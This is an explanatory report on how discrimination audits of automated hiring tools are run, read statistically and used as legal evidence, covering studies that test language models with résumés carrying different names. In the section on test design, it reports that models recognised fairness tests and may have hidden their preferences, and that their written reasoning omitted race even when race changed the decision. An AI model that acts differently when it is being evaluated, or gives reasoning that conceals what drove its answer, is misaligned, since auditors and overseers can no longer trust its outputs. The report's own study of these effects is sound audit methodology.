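# Discrimination Audits of Automated Decision Systems: How Test Results Become Evidence

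## What a discrimination audit has to prove

A discrimination audit of an automated decision system examines whether software that scores, ranks or decides about people unfairly disadvantages some of them because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Employers use such software to screen job applicants, lenders to screen borrowers, and public agencies to screen benefit claimants. Audits range from a journalist's experiment with invented applicants to a formal opinion that the software's owner commissions and pays for, and what they can prove also varies widely.

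Suppose a company advertises a job, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Software from an outside vendor scores each applicant using a résumé and perhaps a questionnaire or the transcript of a recorded interview. A recruiter then looks only at the people who score above a cut-off. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, tools of this kind use data about a candidate to infer how well that person might do the job. They often rely on supervised machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases with known outcomes. The past cases may be employees and their performance reviews. If biased managers wrote the reviews, the scores will tend to reproduce their bias.

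A rejected applicant knows what she submitted, but not her score, the cut-off, who else applied, or whether a person ever looked at her application. The employer may not know much more. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the United States agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns that automated decision systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

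An outsider who can submit invented applications can learn more. She can send in two résumés that differ only in the name, compare the results, and repeat this until she knows how the tool responds to names. She would still need the employer's records to learn how the 2,000 real applicants fared, and her tests don't show why the vendor built the tool as it did.

### Tests and audits

A discrimination audit examines a *decision system*, meaning the software together with the settings its user runs it with. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a dispute over face recognition that shows why the definition includes the settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) put photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold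 of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default. Changing the threshold can change whether a person is matched to a mugshot, so the same code run at 80% and at 99% counts as two different systems.

A *black-box test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs, not its code or inner workings. The résumé pairs above are an example of one type, the *matched-input test*, in which the cases are identical except for a sign of group membership. The other main source of evidence is *outcome analysis*, which compares how groups of real people fared under a system in use.

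Researchers disagree about what counts as an audit. Bandy's (2021) literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, includes any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour, and it treats the human judgement surrounding the software as part of the system. Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an evaluation of a system against predetermined criteria.

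The stricter sense is more useful here because it separates measurement from judgement. "Résumés with women's names scored two points lower on average" is a test result. Judging whether that difference is a failure requires an *audit criterion*, which is a requirement set in advance, and evidence good enough to show whether the system meets it. A researcher can publish the test result without making that judgement, and an auditor can reach a judgement with hardly any testing. When the vendor HireVue hired the firm ORCAA to audit one of its candidate assessments, the auditors relied on HireVue's documentation and on conversations with staff and other interested parties. Brookings reports that they did not independently analyse the company's data or evaluate its models.

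### Treatment and impact

The criterion for a discrimination audit usually comes from law, and United States employment law defines discrimination in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that the first covers intentional acts, while the second covers practices that are not meant to discriminate but in fact fall more heavily on minorities. The Court had accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to a law review note on a later case, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust*, *Griggs* held that an employer may not use a neutral practice that excludes protected people from jobs unless the employer can show that the practice relates to job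 performance.

The two ideas call for different evidence, and a system can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other. Suppose the hiring tool deducts points for gaps in employment, and the women who applied have more gaps than the men. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Emily doesn't change the score, so a matched-input test finds no difference. But in the employer's records, 300 of the 1,000 men scored above the cut-off, compared with only 200 of the 1,000 women. Now suppose the tool slightly lowers the scores of résumés with women's names, but the women in this batch happen to have stronger résumés. Men and women then pass the cut-off at the same rate, so an outcome analysis misses the penalty that a matched-input test would detect.

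Matched-input tests come close to proving disparate treatment but do not prove it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a claimant need only show that race, sex or another listed characteristic was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors also contributed. But a disparate-treatment claim depends on intent, and Cen and Alur state clearly that black-box audits cannot show what a system's developers intended. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) note that claimants typically bring disparate-impact claims against automated systems because it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. They add that some people would apply disparate-treatment analysis to any algorithm that takes a protected attribute as an input, and that others have begun to consider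 it for "reasoning" models, which produce text that looks like a statement of intent.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties at each one. The theory is under political attack. In June 2026, for example, the Justice Department called the EEOC's employment guidelines unconstitutional (Appel, 2026, *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*). But the three steps are written into the statute.

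The claimant first has to show a disparity and tie it to a particular employment practice. For an automated system, this generally means an outcome analysis. In the example, the tool recommends 30% of men and 20% of women. A court may compare these *selection rates* by the ten-point gap, their ratio, or some other measure. Because the claimant must identify a particular practice, she has to isolate the tool's share of the disparity if a recruiter's hunches are mixed in with the scores. The exception is when she can show that the elements of the process cannot be separated for analysis. Title VII then lets her treat the whole process as one practice. The figures are also hard to get, because she needs data on many candidates and starts with only her own.

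The employer can then justify the practice by demonstrating that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Burrows frames this as whether the screening device measures what the job requires. Neither a matched-input test nor an outcome analysis answers that question. The employer needs evidence that the scores track something that matters in the work, for instance that high scorers who were hired went on to do the job better. Without it, the employer loses at this point. This justification is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination, so it matters a good deal which of the two theories the evidence supports.

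If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative* that the employer refuses to adopt. This is another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. For example, the tool might predict performance equally well if it ignored employment gaps, and might then recommend 260 men and 240 women. A lower cut-off for women would not qualify, because Title VII separately forbids different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests.

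Cen and colleagues illustrate this last step with a chart on which each model is a point, with the gap between groups on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis. The first step of the case establishes the gap of the employer's model, and the second establishes its error. The claimant now needs a model with a smaller gap and no more error. Such a model exists unless the employer's is already on the *Pareto frontier*, the line of models whose gap nobody can shrink without adding error.

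Finding the frontier is expensive. In Cen and colleagues' worked example, a claimant challenges a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. She cannot afford the computing power to train a rival model, and when she asks for the training data and then for access to the model itself, the judge accepts each time that these are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate the frontier for a model of the contested size. The claimant would still need a small sample of the employer's training data, along with estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The method is promising, but experiments have so far used only synthetic data, and claimants cannot yet count on it.

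An audit that reports a gap in selection rates completes only the first of the argument's three steps, even if the gap is large and well measured.

### From paired testing to algorithm audits

The matched-input test is much older than the software. In the 1940s, activists in the United States began visiting housing providers to see whether people of colour got equal treatment, according to *AI Auditing*, a 2026 university lecture by Head and Metaxa. By the 1950s, community groups were sending out matched pairs of testers and calling this an "audit", meaning a measure of community practice. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes how two testers who present similar incomes and housing needs ask the same provider about the same type of home, so that the only readily apparent difference between them is the characteristic under test. Each then separately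 writes down what happened. In 1977 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national study of this kind, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) gives the number of testers as 300 Black and 300 white homeseekers.

When two testers in a single pair are treated differently, the cause may be chance. Someone else may have rented the flat between the two visits, or the agent may have been in a hurry. In a study in 2000, researchers estimated the effect of chance directly by sending some providers a third tester of the same race as one of the first two, since race could not explain a difference in treatment between the two testers of the same race. They found that the tests in which the minority tester did better were mostly, perhaps entirely, due to chance, which is why many researchers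 subtract them from the tests in which the white tester did better before reporting a rate of discrimination.

Turner and James also separate testing for research from testing for enforcement. A researcher wants a representative sample and a rigid protocol. HUD's recent contracts bar using information about specific housing providers as evidence in litigation. Someone preparing a lawsuit wants well-documented facts about one landlord and can adapt the test to get them.

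In employment, researchers moved from live testers to written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In the best-known of these correspondence studies, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, using names that employers would associate with Black or white applicants. Head and Metaxa report that white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, while Vecchione and colleagues report that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get one. These findings differ. If white applicants are 50% more likely to get a callback, Black applicants are a third less likely to get one, so anyone quoting an audit has to check which group is the baseline. Studies like this also cover only part of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues note that of more than 100 studies in one review, only 13 followed applicants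 as far as a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

In 2014, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed in *Auditing Algorithms* that researchers apply a similar method to internet platforms. The housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. They recognised that an algorithm audit would instead examine one named company, and so would look more like investigative reporting or a prosecution and meet organised resistance.

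Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. The most obvious was to read the code, but they doubted this would work, because no program contains an instruction to discriminate illegally and harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Researchers could instead collect ordinary users' experiences, or send a platform automated queries and record the answers, but neither method assigns a characteristic at random, so causes are hard to establish. The fourth design, the "sock puppet" audit, applies the paired test to software by using programs that pose as users who differ in a chosen respect. Sandvig and colleagues thought it legally risky under American computer-misuse law at the time, and preferred the fifth design, which recruited real people to do the same thing.

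All this assumed an auditor whom the company had not invited, which is now only one of three kinds. An *internal auditor* works inside the organisation whose system is being audited. A *hired external auditor* is an outside party that the organisation pays to do the audit. An *outside investigator* is a regulator, researcher, journalist or campaign group that the organisation has not hired. The literature names these kinds inconsistently. Cen and Alur call the hired outsider "external" and the unhired one "third-party", yet their own table of legal requirements uses "third-party" for the European Union's notified bodies, which companies pay to assess the AI systems they make.

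Anyone who wants to rely on an audit of the hiring tool must therefore establish several things, roughly in this order. The first is what the auditor measured, either the tool's response to a name or what happened to the 2,000 applicants, and how certain the result is, given the number of cases and the role of chance. The second is which system the auditor tested, either the version and cut-off that the employer actually uses or a copy that the vendor set up for the audit. The third is who did the audit, who paid for it, and which criterion they used to judge the result. The last is how the result will be used, because a regulator choosing which employer to investigate can act on evidence that would not get a claimant past the first step in court.

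## Testing a system with matched cases

Researchers running correspondence studies had to wait for employers to call, but someone testing software can submit the same résumé under forty names in an afternoon. Most of the work is making sure that the matched cases differ only in the sign of group membership, and ruling out chance as the cause of any difference in results.

### Building the pairs

The tester starts with realistic cases, preferably applications that real people submitted for similar jobs. Many of them should be borderline. A tool with a cut-off will reject a very weak résumé and accept an outstanding one under almost any name, so pairs built from those résumés reveal little about how names affect its yes-or-no decisions.

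She then makes two or more versions of each case that differ only in the signal, usually a name. She needs many names for each group, because a difference in results between one Emily and one Lakisha may come from something peculiar to those two names.

It is hard to vary only one signal between matched cases. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to estimate a salary for each version. On average, every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by about 1% to 3%. But besides the name, title and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. When the researchers varied the name line and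 the descriptions separately on 300 of the résumés, the name line had a detectable effect in only some of the models. In those models it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Attributing the whole gap to a woman's name would therefore have overstated the name's effect in those models by a factor of two or three.

The tester also has to check that the system picks up the signal. In the same study, models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but they identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time. In most of the other cases, they answered that they could not tell. A gap between "Black" and "white" versions in that experiment is therefore closer to a gap between candidates with and without a visible ethnicity.

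To keep chance and order from favouring one group, the tester assigns names to cases at random, or runs every case under every name, and shuffles the order. She submits each version as a separate application, with no trace of the system's earlier answers. She records the whole output, including any score, because two versions can receive the same decision but different scores. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. A name could also lower a score without changing the decision, and a tester who recorded only decisions would miss it.

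### Reading a split of 60 to 40

Suppose the tester puts 1,000 pairs through the hiring tool, each pair with one white-associated and one Black-associated name, and gets these counts:

| | Black-associated version advances | Black-associated version does not |
|---|---|---|
| **White-associated version advances** | 500 | 60 |
| **White-associated version does not** | 40 | 400 |

The white-associated versions advanced 560 times (56%) and the Black-associated versions 540 times (54%). In 900 pairs both versions met the same fate, so those pairs carry no information about which name the tool favours. Everything depends on the 100 *discordant* pairs. If the tool favoured neither group, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from 50–50, with *b* and *c* standing for the two discordant counts:

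$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the conventional 5% threshold.

The result depends on the pairing. An analyst who treated the 560 and the 540 as results from two unrelated groups of 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.37 and find no significant difference. The result is also fragile. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a common variant of the formula that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, to correct for counts being whole numbers. With the counts above, that variant gives 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.057, which is above the limit. A finding of discrimination should not depend on which of two textbook formulas the analyst chooses.

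Even at face value, the result establishes only that this tool, at this cut-off, slightly favoured white-associated names in these cases. The *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.54/0.56, or 0.96. Under the four-fifths rule, a United States rule of thumb, a ratio is a sign of adverse impact only if it is below 0.8. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would raise McNemar's statistic to 40 but leave the ratio at 0.96, so a tiny p-value does not indicate a large effect. But a small gap does not rule out a disparate-treatment claim, because the test under Title VII is whether race was a motivating factor, with no minimum size for the gap.

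The 40 pairs that went the other way also need explaining. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, the name changed the outcome in all 100 discordant pairs, a tenth of all pairs, though mostly in no consistent direction. If its answers vary from run to run, many of the 100 may be noise. The tester can check for this variation by submitting the same résumé twice, which serves the same purpose as the third tester in the 2000 housing study.

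Both patterns occur in real tests. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 language models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, only the white-associated name advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black-associated name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-120b produced twice as many discordant pairs, but they split 1,382 to 1,421, which is consistent with chance. Because four pairs shared each job posting and so were not independent, Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the posting as the unit, and their main conclusions held.

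### Teaching applications in Texas

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early tests of language models by this method. A few researchers had already tried name swaps on such models, but this team had unusually good material. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and they used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript, and asked for a hiring score from 1 to 5.

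The first comparison used the scores GPT-3.5 gave the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates were imprecise, and even more precise ones would not have shown whether the scoring was discriminatory, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

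A matched-input test removes that ambiguity. Gaebler and colleagues wrote eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random from three comparable Texas universities, so that the college would not hint at race. They also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

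Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than white candidates, though the gaps were smaller in models from the French company Mistral. The researchers examined only GPT-3.5 further. Its pattern persisted when they changed the wording, removed the interviews and told the model to follow EEOC guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

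In their last experiment, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications and had the model score them again. The groups' relative selection rates hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. If a vendor deletes names before scoring, a name test of its tool will correctly find no effect. But the tool can still penalise people for anything else in the text that correlates with race or gender, so the test offers only what Gaebler and colleagues call "limited assurances".

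### How the test can shape its own result

Later tests produced different results about which group benefits. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023 favoured white-associated names. Of the thirteen newer models, seven favoured Black-associated names by a margin that remained significant after correction for the number of models tested, and none clearly favoured white-associated names. A result for one model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for its successor, but with only one older model, the study is weak evidence of a difference between generations.

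Another possible explanation is the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these claimants when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern held generally, an auditor could find either favouritism or a penalty by choosing the format.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used matched cases to test five recent models in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests in total. They took twelve profiles per field and put each under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four candidates with ties allowed. Before collecting any data, they fixed their main question, which was whether the hiring gap between Black-associated and white-associated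 names reverses when the models rank candidates instead of rating them.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups survived the correction for multiple tests. In hiring, candidates with Black-associated names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study. The interval around the 0.047-point difference barely excluded zero. In the yes-or-no decisions, 56% of candidates advanced overall, and the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

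A null result is evidence against a disparity only to the extent that the test could have detected one. To measure the test's sensitivity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the charity study, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

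Rephrasing the instruction made no detectable difference once each hiring application had an equal number of names from every group. Applications then averaged 3.23 with Black-associated names and 3.17 with white-associated names. An earlier test of one rephrased instruction had shown a much larger gap, 3.01 against 3.43, because the names had been assigned incorrectly. The Black-associated names had landed on weaker applications, which had already averaged 2.96 against 3.39 under the original wording. Vohra and Ravikiran deserve credit for publishing this in full, since it shows that even careful people can make the mistake that matched cases are meant to prevent.

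Being listed first raised a candidate by about a ninth of a place in the ranking, nearly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure. But the uncertainty around that comparison is wide enough to include no difference between the two effects, so the paper's title claims more than its results support. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger order effect in the opposite direction. When four other models compared two résumés, all of them picked the stronger résumé far more often if it came second. Auditors cannot assume which position helps, so they have to rotate the candidates through every position.

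Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether the models could recognize a fairness test. In the simplest version of the ranking test, a model ranks four candidates with identical profiles, each with a name from a different racial group. The models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards to pick the purpose of the request from a list, they chose a fairness test every time. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they described a fairness test 89% of the time.

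The models may have tied the profiles because they recognised the test and hid their preferences, or because a tie is a sensible answer to four copies of one résumé. They also tied every set of four profiles that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often. Since identical content and recognition always occurred together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Either way, such a test yields no estimate of bias, and an auditor would be badly wrong to report the ties as proof of equal treatment.

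When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the racial contrast among profiles of varying quality, the models' open answers mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. On the multiple-choice question, the models selected that explanation 70% of the time, but they also selected it 74% of the time for similar sets with no racial contrast, so the list of options was evidently suggesting the answer. For single applications, none of the open answers mentioned a fairness test. These results favour submitting the versions separately, or disguising them among varied candidates, over placing them side by side.

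### Auditing one decision at a time

All these tests estimate an average tendency, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. Several tools from 2026 apply the same idea to individual decisions. These *counterfactual* tools test what the system would have decided if one thing about the person had been different.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool called the AI Bias Firewall. The auditor divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and a list of protected characteristics and their close proxies. For each person, the tool sets everything on that list to the advantaged group's values, leaves the qualifications unchanged and scores the case again. The difference between the two scores is the measured bias. If it moves the person across the cut-off, the tool flags the decision for human review. In one example,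 a rejected candidate's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The tool's itemised explanation of the difference accounts for only 21.5 of those 38 points because it relies on a linear approximation of the scoring model.

Barach tried the tool on a model trained on Adult, a public census dataset in which a high income stands in for a hiring decision. The tool flagged 8.0% of the model's decisions. Reviewing the 5% with the largest score changes would uncover 55% of the people who lost a favourable decision because of the listed characteristics, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. That comparison favours the tool because Barach identifies those people with the same calculation that ranks them. The results therefore show that the tool sorts its own findings efficiently, but not that it catches most discrimination.

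Changing a listed feature leaves every unlisted proxy in place, and Barach's figures show how much this can matter. When he reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio for sex rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Education and working hours, which he had classed as merit, are correlated with sex and race. The hiring tool that deducts points for employment gaps would pass this audit, as it passes a name test, because neither test changes the gaps.

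Automatically reversing every flagged decision would also take away more than half of the model's approvals. The model approved only 12.8% of people, and about 7% of all decisions were flagged because an approval turned into a rejection. Only 0.9% were flagged because a rejection turned into an approval. This is a good reason to follow Barach in treating a flag as a prompt for review rather than a verdict.

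Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automate the writing of test cases in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They use language models to invent neutral résumés and then add a sign of sex, age, residence, language or disability. Their software computes nine measures, including how often the added sign moves a candidate on or off the shortlist, and labels each result pass, investigate or fail. Automation makes it easy to repeat the test whenever the vendor retrains the system. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the résumés may also change how qualified the candidate seems. They try to prevent this by writing the qualifications first and adding the sign in a separate step. Their labels still need careful interpretation, because one borderline result in their trial came from the neutral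 résumés, to which nobody had added any sign.

### From invented candidates to real ones

Even in a well-run test, a lower score for Black-associated names may not reflect race alone. Keita and colleagues note that names also convey education, income and citizenship. If the names in one group suggest poorer families, part of the gap may be a penalty for class, which Title VII does not cover. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each name in turn to check that no single name drove their results, but that check cannot detect a class signal shared by all the names in a group. Matching the names on social class would help. The distinction may matter little to applicants with these names, who lose the points either way.

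Testers also tend to pick names strongly associated with one group. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used a statistical model to choose the twenty names most typical of each group. Most real applicants have less telling names, so the average effect of names across a real pool may be smaller than in the test. Other signals of group membership can make the overall effect larger. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names and added an affiliation with either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Models still favoured one group, the candidates affiliated with the Black colleges.

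Karvonen and Marks give the best evidence that artificial conditions can hide a gap. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested treated the groups almost equally. When they added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the experiments, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. In the cases Karvonen and Marks checked, the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even where changing the signal had changed the decision.

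The null result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* supports only limited conclusions because Vohra and Ravikiran used prompts of a few sentences with little detail. A tester examining one employer's hiring tool should use that employer's instructions, job descriptions and cut-off.

Finally, a person may make the decision after seeing the software's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose which candidates to interview for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, they followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

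*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more hopeful results from a real recruitment platform. It compares candidate lists that recruiters compiled by searching a database with lists produced by automatic matching and by a mixture of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because searching for candidates is a different task from reviewing a machine's suggestions. A two-point gap in a tool's output could therefore shrink, grow or stay the same by the interview stage, depending on how recruiters work with the tool. In the hiring example, though, the recruiter looks only at applicants above the cut-off, so even a fair recruiter cannot help an applicant whose name lowered her score enough to put her below it.

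## Comparing how groups fare in real decisions

An outcome analysis starts from the employer's records, which must show each applicant's group and the tool's recommendation. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide which applicants to count together and which group to compare them with, because either choice can make a disparity appear or vanish.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

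For any group *g*, the selection rate *s* and the impact ratio *r* are:

$$s_g = \frac{\text{recommended applicants in group } g}{\text{all applicants in group } g} \qquad r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{highest}}}$$

In the hiring example, where the tool recommends 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.67.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, 1978 federal rules that the EEOC (2024) keeps among its regulations. The 0.8 threshold has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive brought in unusual applicants from one group.

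The rule also gives odd results when a tool recommends almost everyone or almost no one. A tool that recommends 99% of men and 81% of women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although it rejects women nineteen times as often as men. A tool that recommends 1% of men and 0.7% of women has a ratio of 0.7 and fails, although the gap is only 0.3 percentage points.

To check whether chance could explain a gap, auditors commonly use the pooled two-proportion z-test. McNemar's test doesn't apply here, because real applicants do not come in matched pairs. With *n* as the number of applicants in each group and *p̂* as the selection rate of the two groups combined, the formula is:

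$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, *p̂* is 0.25 and *z* is about 5.2, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If the tool had recommended three of ten men and two of ten women, the impact ratio would still be 0.67 but *z* would be only 0.5, so an auditor needs both the ratio and *z*.

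The guidelines may not last. After the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. But the White House's regulatory office had meanwhile renewed its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Rescission would remove the 0.8 benchmark from the EEOC's regulations but leave Title VII unchanged.

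### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, with these results:

| | Group X recommended | Group Y recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 (group Y) |
| **Job B** | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 (group X) |
| **Both jobs pooled** | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and *z* exceeds 4 in both. When the two jobs are pooled, each group has a selection rate of 55%, so the tool looks even although it selects group Y applicants for job A at a much lower rate than the other group.

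Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 160 members of group X apply for the first job and 40 for the second, while group Y does the reverse, the pooled rates are 68% for X and 32% for Y. The impact ratio is 0.47, although neither job has any disparity. Separating the jobs is therefore more accurate, and it doesn't always make the vendor's results look worse.

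It is also closer to what the guidelines require. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers should keep information on adverse impact "for each job". When one employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from places where others used the same procedure in the same manner and in similar circumstances. A vendor's average over hundreds of unrelated jobs doesn't meet those conditions.

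### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics normally recommends those who score above 0.5.

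The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants the tool did not recommend. The simplification is reasonable, though some employers used three or five tiers instead of two.

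Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group's impact ratio was above 0.8, which is consistent with pymetrics' own published analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

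A study of AI hiring algorithms found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions, or 10.6%, and on Asian applicants in 47, or 5.3%. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, and the rate in the remaining positions is unknown. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, incorrectly describes the 10.6% as a share of the jobs in the dataset.

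Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.87% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because a significance test detects a disparity more easily when many people apply. The 82 positions averaged nearly 490 Black applications each, compared with an average of at most 200 across all testable positions.

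To estimate how many people the disparities affected, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more applications from each group the tool would have recommended at these positions if it had matched the rate of the most-selected group. The shortfall for Black applicants was 11,513, or about 29 for every 100 of their applications to these positions. Asian applicants had the largest shortfall by count, 29,320, as HR Dive reported, but as a share of all applications from each group, the Black shortfall was about twice as large (7.45% against 3.75%).

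These figures are easy to mix up. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%. The summary's 40,000 lost recommendations combine the Black and Asian shortfalls, while Lichtenberg's "nearly 40,000" is the number of Black applications to the affected positions.

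Even grouping similar jobs concealed most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical occupations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. The overall ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering.

One limitation is that the study applies an American standard to many positions that American employment law may not cover. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

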